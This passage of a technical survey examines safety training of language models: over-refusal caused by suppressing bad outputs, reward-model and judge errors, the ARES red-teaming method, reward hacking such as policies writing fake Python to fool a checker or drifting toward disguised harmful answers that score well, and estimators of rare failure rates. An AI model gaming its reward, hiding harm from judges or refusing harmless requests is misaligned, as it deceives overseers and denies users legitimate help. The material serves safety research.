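Users are most likely to notice lost usefulness as over-refusal, when a model declines harmless requests. Squeezing could cause this. Suppose the four tokens each open a different kind of answer to a hostile prompt: a refusal at 70%, a safe and helpful answer at 20%, a vague one at 10%, and a dangerous one at 0.01%. One full step against the dangerous opening raises refusals to 80% and cuts safe, helpful answers to 14%. The same parameters handle harmless requests that look similar, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, so some of the shift would probably carry over to those requests.

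The published RePULSe samples fit this account but do not establish it. SmolLM answered all four hostile prompts shown with nearly the same compliment and disclaimer. Ren lists such stock disclaimers as a known symptom of overly aggressive preference training. But SmolLM may have produced them before RePULSe training, since they are common in chat models.

The policy's sensible answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence against over-refusal, because those questions don't resemble anything harmful. Zhao and colleagues judged usefulness by average return and by reading samples, and neither measures how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Suppose such requests make up 1% of the test prompts, training makes the model refuse half of them, and a refusal scores three points less than a good answer. Average reward would then fall by only 0.015 points, and it might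 not fall at all if the reward model gives cautious answers higher scores.

A developer would therefore need to measure refusals separately, on harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones, and compare methods at the same failure rate. Otherwise, a method that only makes the model refuse more could appear to improve safety without making the model less helpful. MART's helpfulness threshold guards against this during training. Gradient ascent on bad samples has no equivalent and depends on the reward term to score a useful answer above a refusal.

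## ARES and the failures a reward model does not see

A reward threshold selects some harmless text and misses any bad output with a good score. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) search for bad outputs with good scores, then repair both the reward model and the policy.

### False positives when failures are rare

Suppose that one output in 10,000 is a failure, and that a filter catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs. Out of a million outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 good outputs, so only about 8% of the flagged outputs are failures. If the failure rate falls to one in a million and the filter's error rates stay the same, that share falls below 0.1%.

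The general rule is

failures per good output, among flagged outputs = failures per good output, among all outputs × (catch rate / false-positive rate)

The last ratio is 900 in this example. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, shows that when 1% of cases are positive, the ratio must be at least 99 for half the flags to be right. For one failure in 10,000 outputs, the ratio must be at least 9,999, so the filter's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

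False positives also change what the training optimises. Lowering the log-probability of filtered samples minimises the logarithm of the chance that the filter flags an output, which equals log Z only if the filter makes no mistakes. In the example, the filter flags 0.109% of outputs. Removing every failure it catches would lower the logarithm by 0.09, and halving the false positives would lower it by 0.61. Training would therefore mostly teach the policy to avoid harmless text that the filter flags. This does little damage if the text is nonsense, but it makes the policy less useful if the text is something like frank medical advice.

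The false-positive rate depends on which harmless outputs the developer tests. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. When 2% of cases were attacks, 11.7% of one detector's alerts were right if the harmless cases were ordinary, but only 3.9% were right if the harmless cases were all difficult.

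*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how bad this can get with language models. The researchers attacked four open models, collected outputs that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. Only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) One attack, Best-of-N, draws up to 10,000 outputs and looks for one that a judge flags, much as a developer would when filtering for rare failures. In one comparison it seemed to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false positives.

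### Missed failures

The same filter misses 10 of the 100 failures in every million outputs. Suppose training makes the failures the filter catches a hundred times rarer and doesn't change the rate of those it misses. The caught failures fall from 90 per million to 0.9, and the total falls from 100 to 10.9. A developer who counted only caught failures would record a hundredfold improvement, although the true rate had fallen only about ninefold. The filter would now catch only 8% of the remaining failures.

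Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, measured this effect in a real training run. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using as the reward the probability that an answer was harmless according to Jev, a commercial safety judge. A separate classifier, Qwen3Guard, graded the answers to hostile prompts. The table compares the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299 in two runs:

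| | Harmful answers that Jev confidently passed | Other harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 1.48% → 0.54% | 8.8% → 2.5% |
| Second run | 1.74% → 1.30% | 12.2% → 2.7% |

In the second run, the share of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed rose from about 13% to 32%. The missed harm still shrank, as it did in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, though only seven of the decreases were statistically significant. The worked example is therefore somewhat pessimistic, probably because training against one harmful answer also makes similar ones less likely.

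A filter's catch rate can also fall because the policy has become more capable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one study, a checker rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

### Bad outputs that score well

Training can also make missed failures more common. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy in which each output has its own logit. Under ordinary reward training, the logit of output y changes at the rate

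p(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

Suppose a policy answers a hostile request with a refusal 60% of the time (reward 1), blatant instructions 30% of the time (reward −6) and disguised instructions 10% of the time (reward 2). The average reward is −1. Refusals and disguised instructions both score above that, so training at first makes both more common. Once training has removed the blatant instructions, the average is above 1, so refusals score below it and disguised instructions begin to displace them.

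The factor p(y) slows this down for rare outputs. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong rewards for initially improbable outputs barely affect training over a limited period, but long runs lack this protection. With a KL coefficient of 0.2, training to the optimum would make a failure that scores one point above every other answer about 148 times more common, raising a failure rate of one in 100,000 to about one in 675. Squeezing can make this worse if the most likely alternative is a bad output that passes the filter.

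Errors of this kind can ruin a model. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a deliberately corrupted checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation Python code with invented results, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the word was "Certainly", the model stopped improving at 64.3%. Wrongly rejecting some correct answers mostly just delayed learning. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their review that whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a less artificial case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to favour apologies and the policy apologised persistently until training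 collapsed.

The usual checks may not reveal the problem. In the robot experiments of *CriticHack* (2026), policies learned to stack the wrong object more often while succeeding more often at the real task. The reward model still looked accurate because it gave low scores to most of the failures used to test it.

A hard cut-off may make the problem worse. Lee and colleagues also trained Llama with a pass-or-fail reward, 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 50% and 0 otherwise. The rate of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed then rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. All eight answers to a hostile prompt received the same reward 92% of the time, so most of these prompts gave no training signal. Yet the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so the training would have looked successful on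 that benchmark alone. This is only indirect evidence about filtering, because the cut-off set the reward for ordinary GRPO and did not select samples for gradient ascent.

### Moving the threshold

A stricter threshold η reduces false positives but misses more failures. Suppose that rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, centred on 1 for good outputs and on −6 for failures, and that one output in 10,000 is a failure:

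| Threshold η | Failures caught | Good outputs flagged | Failures among selected samples | Draws per caught failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 93% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 10,700 |
| −5 | 69% | 0.13% | 5% | 14,500 |
| −7 | 31% | 0.003% | 49% | 32,400 |
| −9 | 7% | 0.00003% | 96% | 150,000 |

At a reward cutoff of −9, nearly every selected sample is a failure, but training never acts directly on 93% of failures. These failures look milder and may also be the least similar to the selected samples.

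A developer can reduce the trade-off by sending uncertain cases to a better judge. When Lee and colleagues raised Jev's required confidence from 93% to 99%, the share of harmful answers that it confidently missed fell from 11.2% to 1.9%. But 63% of all answers then went to the second judge, which removed much of the benefit of having a cheap first judge.

No threshold works well if the scores hardly separate good outputs from bad. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judge JailJudge scored a harmful output from Llama-3.1-8B as more harmful than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. This test was unusually hard because it included only outputs that another judge had already flagged, which removed the obviously harmless ones. A filter for rare failures faces a similar difficulty, since the harmless outputs it is most likely to select by mistake are the ones that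 look bad.

### How ARES searches for shared failures

ARES tries to improve the scores themselves. Liang and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model as the reward model. A third model, the Safety Mentor, writes the attacks. It has 8 billion parameters, and its developers had modified it to stop it from refusing.

The Safety Mentor builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a digital forensics expert asks for detailed steps for making a deepfake, supposedly to educate a jury. The Safety Mentor also writes a harmful answer and a safe one to the same prompt. The policy then answers the prompt, and a separate language model, the judge, rates the policy's answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (extremely harmful). Meanwhile, the reward model scores the Safety Mentor's two answers. ARES sorts the failures by which model needs repair:

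| Policy's answer | Reward model | What the case helps repair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Gives the Safety Mentor's harmful answer a high score | Reward model |
| Harmful | Gives the harmful answer a low score | Policy |
| Harmful | Gives the harmful answer a high score | Both |

A reward threshold would find only the harmful answers with low scores. ARES can find the others because the judge doesn't use the reward.

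The search begins with 500 rounds of random combinations. After that, every successful attack raises the weight of the components it used:

new weight = old weight × (1 + 0.2 × judge's score / 5 + 0.2 × reward / 40)

The reward term can add at most 0.2, and a cap of 0.15 on each weight keeps any one component from dominating. An attack with a judge's score of 5 and a reward of 20 raises the weight by 30%. The search therefore favours outputs that are both harmful and well rewarded. Related components also gain weight, which encourages variety. Compared with purely random combinations, this adaptive search raised the repaired policy's share of safe answers on HarmBench from 88% to 95%.

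### Repairing the reward model first

Liang and colleagues repair the reward model before the policy because a policy trained on the old scores would keep earning rewards for the same failures. They fine-tune the reward model on pairs of answers to score the safe one above the harmful one. They then train the policy with a variant of GRPO, using the repaired reward model and the prompts that had drawn harmful answers. Both stages also include general helpfulness data and the FalseReject dataset, which discourages unnecessary refusals.

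The first column of results below is for the policy after ordinary helpfulness training. The second is for the same two-stage repair with 10,800 standard safety examples in place of the ARES cases. The third repairs only the policy, using 3,000 ARES prompts and the original reward model, and the last is the full method with 4,000 cases:

| Test | Helpfulness training only | Both repaired, standard data | Policy repaired, ARES data | Both repaired, ARES data |
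|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, StrongREJECT | 79% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe answers, HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 86% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 7% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 48% | 61% | 58% | 56% |
| School mathematics, GSM8K | 80% | 77% | 81% | 82% |

Repairing both models left 5% of HarmBench answers unsafe, compared with 14% when only the policy was repaired. The full method had more training cases, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because with only 2,000 cases it left 9% unsafe. Liang and colleagues did not test repairing only the reward model or repairing the policy first, so the main support for repairing the reward model first is the argument about flawed rewards.

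The policy stayed about as useful after the repair. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, went from 52.0% to 51.8%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 7% to 10%, and without FalseReject they reached 19%. The gain in general knowledge is less impressive because the original model scored 57% before helpfulness training lowered its score.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher, the repaired model improved mainly on safety:

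| Part of RewardBench | Original reward model | Repaired reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that a model should not answer (DoNotAnswer) | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| XSTest, should answer | 95.2% | 93.4% |
| Difficult chat | 84.0% | 83.6% |
| Reasoning | 98.3% | 98.2% |

The repaired reward model misses fewer harmful answers but is slightly more likely to prefer an unnecessary refusal. RewardBench results also give little evidence about whether a filter would work. If a refusal scores 8 and a harmful answer scores −2, the ranking is correct, but a filter with a threshold of −7 still lets the harmful answer through.

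When Liang and colleagues attacked the repaired system again, the share of attempts that found a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. They describe many of the remaining cases as ambiguous. The second search used the same kinds of attack as the first, so it would not have revealed unfamiliar ones. ARES isn't designed to stop attacks such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and it searches for hostile prompts, not for rare bad answers to ordinary ones. Further rounds of repair might help, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator trained together can converge on the same errors unless developers check them against outside preferences or strong adversaries.

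### Whether other judges and people agree

ARES evaluates its results more independently than RePULSe, which used one reward model for both training and evaluation. But the same judge chose the cases for repair and graded the final answers, so any harm it consistently missed would have been neither repaired nor measured. To check the judge, Liang and colleagues had three security researchers label 100 answers from the search. The researchers agreed with every "safe" verdict and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with 98% of the "safe" verdicts and 97% of the "unsafe" ones.

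These figures look far better than the 22% in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, partly because failures were common during the ARES search. If a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs, about 97% of its flags are correct when 63.5% of outputs are failures, but only about 15% are correct when 1% of outputs are failures. The sample of 100 answers therefore gives little reason to trust the judge's flags on a policy that rarely fails.

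Lee and colleagues had two annotators check answers from late in training. These included 60 answers that Qwen3Guard had flagged but Jev had confidently passed, and only 13.3% of the 60 were judged harmful. Qwen3Guard's flags thus overstated missed harm by a factor of seven to nine, so the missed-harm percentages given earlier are probably too high. The annotators also often disagreed, and they never both called the same confidently passed answer harmful.

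Adding more judges may not help much, because they tend to miss the same things. Ten of the answers Jev confidently passed were harmful according to the final human label. GPT-4o mini caught none, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one. On a separate set of human-labelled answers, Jev confidently missed 30 harmful ones, and the open classifier Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30. If the two judges' errors had been independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three.

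Reward models seem to match human judgement least well on the things people rank lowest. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score thousands of words and short phrases as answers to a question asking for the greatest thing ever. They compared the scores with a public ranking built from 1.8 million human choices. Agreement was 0.19 for the 100 items people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship.

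The reward models also differed most from each other in their lowest scores. When Christian and colleagues scored every token in each model's vocabulary, one model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence. Another model from the same developer gave them mainly to fragments of computer code, though "homosexuals" was also near the bottom. These tests used very short answers, so full replies may give different results. Christian and colleagues suggest that the weakness at the low end may come partly from developers asking people which answer is better and not which is worse.

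## Measuring whether a rare failure has become rarer

Even with a judge that never made mistakes, a developer would have to count enough failures to show that training had reduced them. Ordinary tests are far too small to do this for rare failures. Several teams published more efficient ways to estimate rare failure rates in 2026, but most of these methods can miss some kinds of failure entirely.

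### How many outputs a comparison needs

If a model fails with probability Z, the chance that n outputs contain no failure is (1 − Z)^n, or about exp(−nZ). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

exp(−nZ) = 0.05, so Z = log(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 outputs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 3,300. After 50,000, it is 6 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 17,000. If the failure was already rarer than that before training, a test with no failures afterwards is little evidence that training reduced the rate. A model that fails once in 100,000 outputs has a 61% chance of producing no failures in 50,000 outputs with no extra training, and a 78% chance if training halves the rate.

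Showing that the rate has fallen takes failures from the old model and a large sample from the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs roughly this many outputs from each model:

n = 7.85 × (Z₁ + Z₂) / (Z₁ − Z₂)²

Here Z₁ is the failure rate before training and Z₂ is the rate after. Distinguishing a rate of 10⁻⁵ from 5 × 10⁻⁶ takes about 4.7 million outputs from each model, which would contain about 47 failures before training and 24 after.

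| Effect of training | Failures expected before training | Outputs per model, Z₁ = 10⁻⁴ | Outputs per model, Z₁ = 10⁻⁵ | Outputs per model, Z₁ = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer failures | 1,490 | 15 million | 149 million | 15 billion |
| Half as many | 47 | 470,000 | 4.7 million | 470 million |
| A tenth as many | 11 | 110,000 | 1.1 million | 110 million |

Small tests can also rank two models wrongly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When the models always chose the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling, Llama looked safer than Qwen until there were about 1,000 samples per request. With 10,000 samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Some of these answers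 may have been false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model always refused.

### Steering a model towards failure

The same researchers need fewer samples because they draw them from a steered proposal model, q, that fails often. They estimate Z by averaging the importance weights, counting non-failures as zero.

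Building q involves running 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through the model and comparing its average internal activations on the two sets. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of the activations along this direction makes the model comply more often.

Removing too much would make q's failures quite unlike the original model's, and the weights would then vary widely. The researchers therefore mix some of the original model's probabilities into each token choice, and can switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests, then apply them to all requests.

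They checked the results against 10,000 plain samples per request. Most estimates from 1,000 steered samples agreed well with these, and the method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. About 500 steered samples were enough to estimate rates near 10⁻⁴. The method also worked at least as well as plain sampling on ordinary questions, 20 of which invited flattery and 20 of which invited made-up facts.

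The known answers were imprecise for the lowest rates, since one failure in 10,000 samples is consistent with any rate from about 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling had found no failure, so it can't confirm much lower estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4.

### What a steered model can miss

The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every failure that p can, but the result of a typical run may still be much too low. Suppose a model answers a hostile request with blunt instructions 6 times in 100,000, and with a refusal that then reveals the instructions 4 times in 100,000. Steering it away from refusals makes the blunt answers common but might cut the refusals that reveal instructions to 1 in 10 million.

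A test with 500 steered samples has only a 0.005% chance of including a disguised answer. Without one, the estimated failure rate is about 6 in 100,000, below the true rate of 10 in 100,000. If one does appear, it gets a weight of 400, which raises the estimate to about 80%. These errors cancel out over a vast number of repetitions, but a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly get the low estimate.

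Mixing in the original model's token probabilities does little to limit the weights. With a 10% share at each token, the weight of a 50-token output could in principle reach 10⁵⁰. Drawing a tenth of the complete outputs from the original model would cap every weight at 10, but disguised answers would be no more common in that tenth than in plain sampling.

An estimate that is 40% too low is good enough for judging the size of a risk, but the failures it misses can make a comparison of the rates before and after training badly wrong. If training removes the blunt answers but not the disguised ones, the estimate falls almost to zero, while the true rate falls only from 10 to 4 in 100,000. This could easily happen if the developer used similar steering to find the training samples, because the same failures would then be missing from both the training samples and the test results.

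### Training a copy to fail

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the proposal instead of steering it. The method starts with a copy of the model and adjusts its weights through small added modules. Training raises a score that should increase as the event becomes more likely, while a KL penalty keeps the copy close to the original. The penalty increases when the importance weights become too uneven. Each proposal takes 300 training steps of 128 outputs.

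They tested this on GPT-2 and on a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters, mainly on whether a particular token appears anywhere in the output. These events aren't dangerous, but their probabilities can be calculated accurately without waiting for the token to appear. At every position, the model assigns the token v some probability, so

chance that v appears = average over ordinary outputs of Σ p(v | text so far)

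The sum stops once v has appeared. With about a million ordinary outputs, this method estimated the probability of one event at about 4 × 10⁻⁹, with a standard error of 0.7%. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within a 10% error by counting appearances would take about 10¹¹ outputs. The two-token RePULSe experiment used a similar calculation for its list of offensive words. For failures that a word list can define, a developer could use this method on longer outputs without a proposal distribution.

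For ten events in 50-token GPT-2 outputs, with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Including training the proposal, the method used about 950 times less compute. For events this rare, the average reduction was above 800-fold at every output length and accuracy level shown. With 10-token outputs, Gemma-2 needed about 1,400 samples and GPT-2 about 350.

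The advantage was smaller for more complex events. When three words had to appear in a set order, the method used 1/35 as much compute as plain sampling for an event with a probability of about 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁴, roughly the failure rate in the SmolLM experiment, it used more than twice as much compute as plain sampling because of the training.

Accuracy to within a factor of ten is also too coarse for most comparisons. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, two such estimates can differ 26-fold by chance. Even at the strictest accuracy shown, about a factor of three, two estimates can differ fivefold by chance. Detecting a halving of the failure rate would require each estimate to be accurate to within a factor of about 1.6.

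The method can badly underestimate an event's probability when the training score favours only some of the ways the event can happen. The proposal then concentrates on those ways, and the KL penalty cannot restore the others. As with small batches, the importance weights can look normal even when this happens. When Yang and colleagues used a proposal trained to produce the word "connect" for events that allowed other words instead or required additional ones, the error grew in both cases. A developer studying dangerous answers would also have to design a suitable training score, which is much harder than raising the probability of a known word.

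They also tested another team's method, which repeatedly rewrites the ends of outputs and favours changes that raise a score. It found no occurrences of three events with probabilities below 10⁻⁵, so it estimated each probability as zero. The method's standard convergence check can pass even when it has found no occurrences of an event.

### Methods that leave the model unchanged

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* describes a method that needs no proposal distribution, because it copies and merges partial outputs while sampling every token from the original model. If the developer later changes the definition of a failure, the same samples still give an unbiased estimate, whereas a proposal distribution built for the old definition may miss the new failures. The method can miss failures that show no early warning, because it samples few continuations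 of partial outputs that look harmless.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method for estimating a failure rate over many prompts. It needs only the target model's answers, so it works on commercial models. RareTrap generates a list of 200 random numbers and uses a second model's token embeddings (the numerical form in which a model represents tokens) to turn them into a 40-token prompt. It scores the answers to 1,000 such prompts, keeps the prompts with the worst 10% of answers, and makes small changes to the numbers behind them. It accepts a change only if the new answer is at least as bad as the cut-off for that 10%. Each round raises the cut-off and multiplies the estimate by 0.1, until some answers reach the target level.

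RareTrap studied extremely long answers and endless repetition. Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning effort, wrote at least 20,000 tokens for an estimated 0.034% of prompts. RareTrap used 3,700 answers for this estimate, and the same number of plain samples would contain only about one answer that long.

In four test settings, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered. The search could miss an isolated group of dangerous prompts if none of the early prompts resembled them. Tied scores can also bias the estimate.

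The failure rate RareTrap measures depends heavily on which model's embeddings it uses to build the prompts. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B gave overlong answers to 54.5% of prompts built from its own embeddings, but to only 0.9% of those built from a small Qwen model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore caution that these figures are not failure rates in actual use. To compare a model before and after training, the developer should build the prompts from a separate, fixed model, since training could change the target's own embeddings and therefore the prompts.

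### One prompt or a population of prompts

Rewording a prompt can change its failure probability by orders of magnitude. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports an estimated failure probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² for a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the worst of 25 ordinary rewrites of it. In a check with 100 plain samples per request, Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and to 31% of their worst rewrites. This supports the high estimates for rewrites but can't verify the very low ones.

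Training can therefore make failures much rarer on most prompts without making the model much safer overall. Suppose people use 1,000 prompts equally often. On 999 of them the model fails once in a million responses, and on the last one it fails once in a hundred. If training makes failures on the 999 prompts a hundred times rarer but doesn't change the failure rate on the last one, the total number of failures falls by only 9%.

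Jones and colleagues forecast the risk over a large population of prompts from a smaller test. They distinguish three quantities:

- the highest Z among n prompts
- the share of prompts with Z above a chosen level
- the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one answer, which is 1 − (1 − Z(x₁)) × (1 − Z(x₂)) × … × (1 − Z(xₙ))

The researchers convert each prompt's Z to −log(−log Z) and plot this against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. The points for the highest-scoring prompts tend to fall on a straight line. The researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

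Suppose the worst 1% of prompts have failure rates of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst 0.1% have rates of at least 10⁻⁴. Making the group ten times smaller reduces the size of the exponent by a third. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts would have a failure rate of about 10⁻²·⁷, or one failure in about 460 answers, and the worst of 100,000 would have a rate of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or one in about 60.

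The researchers tested the method on Claude models, using requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To get true values for comparison with little compute, they mostly calculated the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which misses other harmful answers. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest Z among up to 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

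These forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they don't. Attackers, for example, may change their requests in response to the model. Training can also make the forecast misleading. If a developer trains on the ten worst prompts and then fits a new line to the same test set, the forecast will look better even if similar prompts outside the set are as dangerous as before. A fair comparison needs new prompts, and giving the same ones to the model before and after training would reduce the noise.

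*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* combines its estimates of Z with a similar calculation. The researchers used 30% of 7,725 rewritten requests to predict the worst cases among the rest, and the predictions were good. However, they split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both parts, and the test gives little evidence about entirely new requests.

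Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate a different population rate, the chance that a random input makes a given token the model's top prediction. In their tests on very small models, the best estimator depended on whether underestimates counted as worse than overestimates. One method tended to overestimate, which can be safer when deciding whether to release a model. A consistent error matters less when comparing a model before and after training, because if both estimates are ten times too high, their ratio is still right. But if training changes that factor, the ratio will be wrong.

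### No before-and-after study

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used these estimators before and after training on filtered samples, or to supply samples for such training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the failures their search finds could guide alignment work. Eshra and colleagues propose a loop of finding failures, training against them and estimating the rate again, but leave the training to others.

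RePULSe comes closest to the second idea, because its proposal already supplies weighted bad outputs for training. Zhao and colleagues measured the results by counting failures in plain samples, except in the two-token problem. They could also have estimated Z from the proposal's samples with little extra computation. But the policy had trained against exactly the failures that this proposal could find, so the estimate might have exaggerated the improvement. A proposal built differently, and rebuilt for the trained model, would be a more independent test.

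Plain samples would still be a useful check. In the example with disguised answers, 50,000 plain outputs sampled after training would have an 86% chance of including at least one failure that the steered estimate missed.
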